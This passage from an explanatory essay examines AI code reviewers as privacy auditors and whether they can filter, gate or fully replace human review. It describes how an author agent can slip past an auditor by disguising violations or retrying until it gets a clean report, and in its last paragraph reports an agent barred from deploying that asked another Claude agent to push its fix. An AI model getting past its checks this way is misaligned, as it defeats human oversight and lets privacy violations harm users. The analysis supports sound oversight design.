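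Suppose the code contains 100 violations and the auditor reports 80. Each time the agent revises a reported violation, it has a 70% chance of removing it, a 10% chance of leaving it in a form that the auditor misses, and a 20% chance of getting the same report again. After a few rounds, the agent has removed about 70 violations and disguised about 10. About 30 remain, including the 20 that the auditor never reported, and the auditor now reports none of them. Its 80% recall was measured before the loop started and doesn't apply to the code that the company ships.

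A model's inconsistency adds to the problem. If it reports a particular violation 80% of the time, an agent that makes only irrelevant edits has an 89% chance of getting at least one clean report within ten attempts (1 − 0.8^10), if the attempts are independent. An auditor avoids this if it carries each finding forward and closes it only after checking the new version for that specific fault.

Some settings make an automated reviewer less likely to report violations after the first round. By default, Code Review treats a breach of the project's general instruction file as a minor issue. Its documentation also suggests a rule that suppresses new minor issues after the first review, so that a small fix doesn't lead to more comments about style. If a company adopted that rule and kept its privacy policy in the general file, and the second version of an agent's code began logging an email address,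 the reviewer would not report it.

Developers' reactions can weaken an auditor more slowly. Each Code Review comment has approve and disapprove buttons, and Anthropic uses the counts to tune the reviewer. Developers can disapprove of a false alarm, but a missed violation has no comment to react to. Tuning on these reactions alone would therefore tend to improve precision but could let recall fall.

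There is little direct evidence of how often any of this happens. Newman and colleagues interviewed developers who had tried and failed to coach an author's agent towards a proper fix, and one who blocked a change and received a very similar one a month later. In their larger survey, however, developers who said authors now ignored review comments less often outnumbered those who said authors ignored them more often. The deployment figures count closed discussions, so they don't measure how many faults remained in the code. A company could estimate this by having a second auditor examine a sample of the code that passed, without ever giving its findings to the agent.

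### Filter, gate or only check

Whether a model reviewer is good enough depends on what happens to the code it approves. It can act as a filter, which comments on a change before a person reviews it, or as a gate, which blocks the change until someone deals with the problems it found. If it is the only check, the code it approves goes into the product without anyone reading it.

The evidence best supports using a model as a filter before human review. Developers act on most of the model's comments, and at Anthropic the automated reviewer would have caught bugs that people had missed. In one case it flagged a one-line change that would have broken a service's authentication, and the engineer later said they would not have noticed the problem. If the model misses a violation, the company is no worse off than before, provided people still read the code as carefully. The survey gives reason to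 doubt that they do, and one interviewee said that "lots of people just rubber stamp PRs". A company should therefore check whether its reviewers find fewer violations once a model has commented.

**A gate that blocks changes** makes sense for narrow rules with a clear answer, such as a ban on sending anything from the fraud module to the advertising service. Static analysis can check many of these rules consistently and with little compute. A model's false alarms do more harm here because they block lawful changes, 495 of them in the earlier example. A model's finding should hold up a change only until a person responds to it.

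By default, Code Review does not block changes, and a change can still go ahead if its review crashes, times out or exceeds the monthly budget. To block changes that violate privacy rules, a company would have to classify privacy violations as important in its review instructions and write a program that blocks a change based on the number of important findings, or if the review did not finish. Anthropic's example instructions already include a check that log lines contain no email addresses or user IDs.

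Clinton describes how Anthropic tests new AI reviewers before relying on them. People must approve a new agent's comments until the team trusts it, and staff try to slip malicious changes past it. This is a sensible way to decide whether a reviewer can be trusted to block bad code, and a company could do the same with planted privacy violations. Anthropic hasn't published how many of the malicious changes its reviewers caught.

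**A model as the only check** has the weakest support, but companies already do this for part of their code. When Anthropic launched Code Review in March 2026, it said that approving changes was "still a human call". Clinton describes a system in which Claude reviews and merges some changes, and people examine a sample of those approvals, weighted towards riskier code. Regulated and critical code still needs a person's approval. Willison, a software developer, wrote in July 2026 that the Claude Code team reviews critical changes by hand and increasingly leaves the product's "outer layers" to automated review. Intercom, which makes customer service software, approves 19% of its changes automatically. According to Clinton, it doubled its deployments while downtime caused by faulty changes fell by 35%.

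That result is encouraging for bugs that break a product, but it is weak evidence about privacy. A game that sends device IDs without consent keeps working, so nobody gets an alert. If 19% of 10,000 daily changes had no human reader, 1% of those unread changes broke a privacy rule, and the auditor caught 80% of the violations, about four a day would still go into the product, or nearly 1,400 a year. If low-risk changes broke the rules only a tenth as often, the total would be about 140 a year.

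Automatic approval therefore depends on sorting changes by risk correctly. The code's location is a useful guide, because a company can require a person to approve every change to its payment or login systems. The size of a change is a poor guide, since the change that nearly broke authentication at Anthropic was a single line that looked routine. A single line that adds a device ID to an advertising log would look just as routine.

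Agents can also get around a restriction that a company thought would hold. Anthropic has an agent that investigates failures and is allowed to write a fix but not to put it into the product. After a model upgrade, the agent messaged another Claude agent, which had permission to write code, and asked it to push the fix. The company caught this because a person still had to approve the change.
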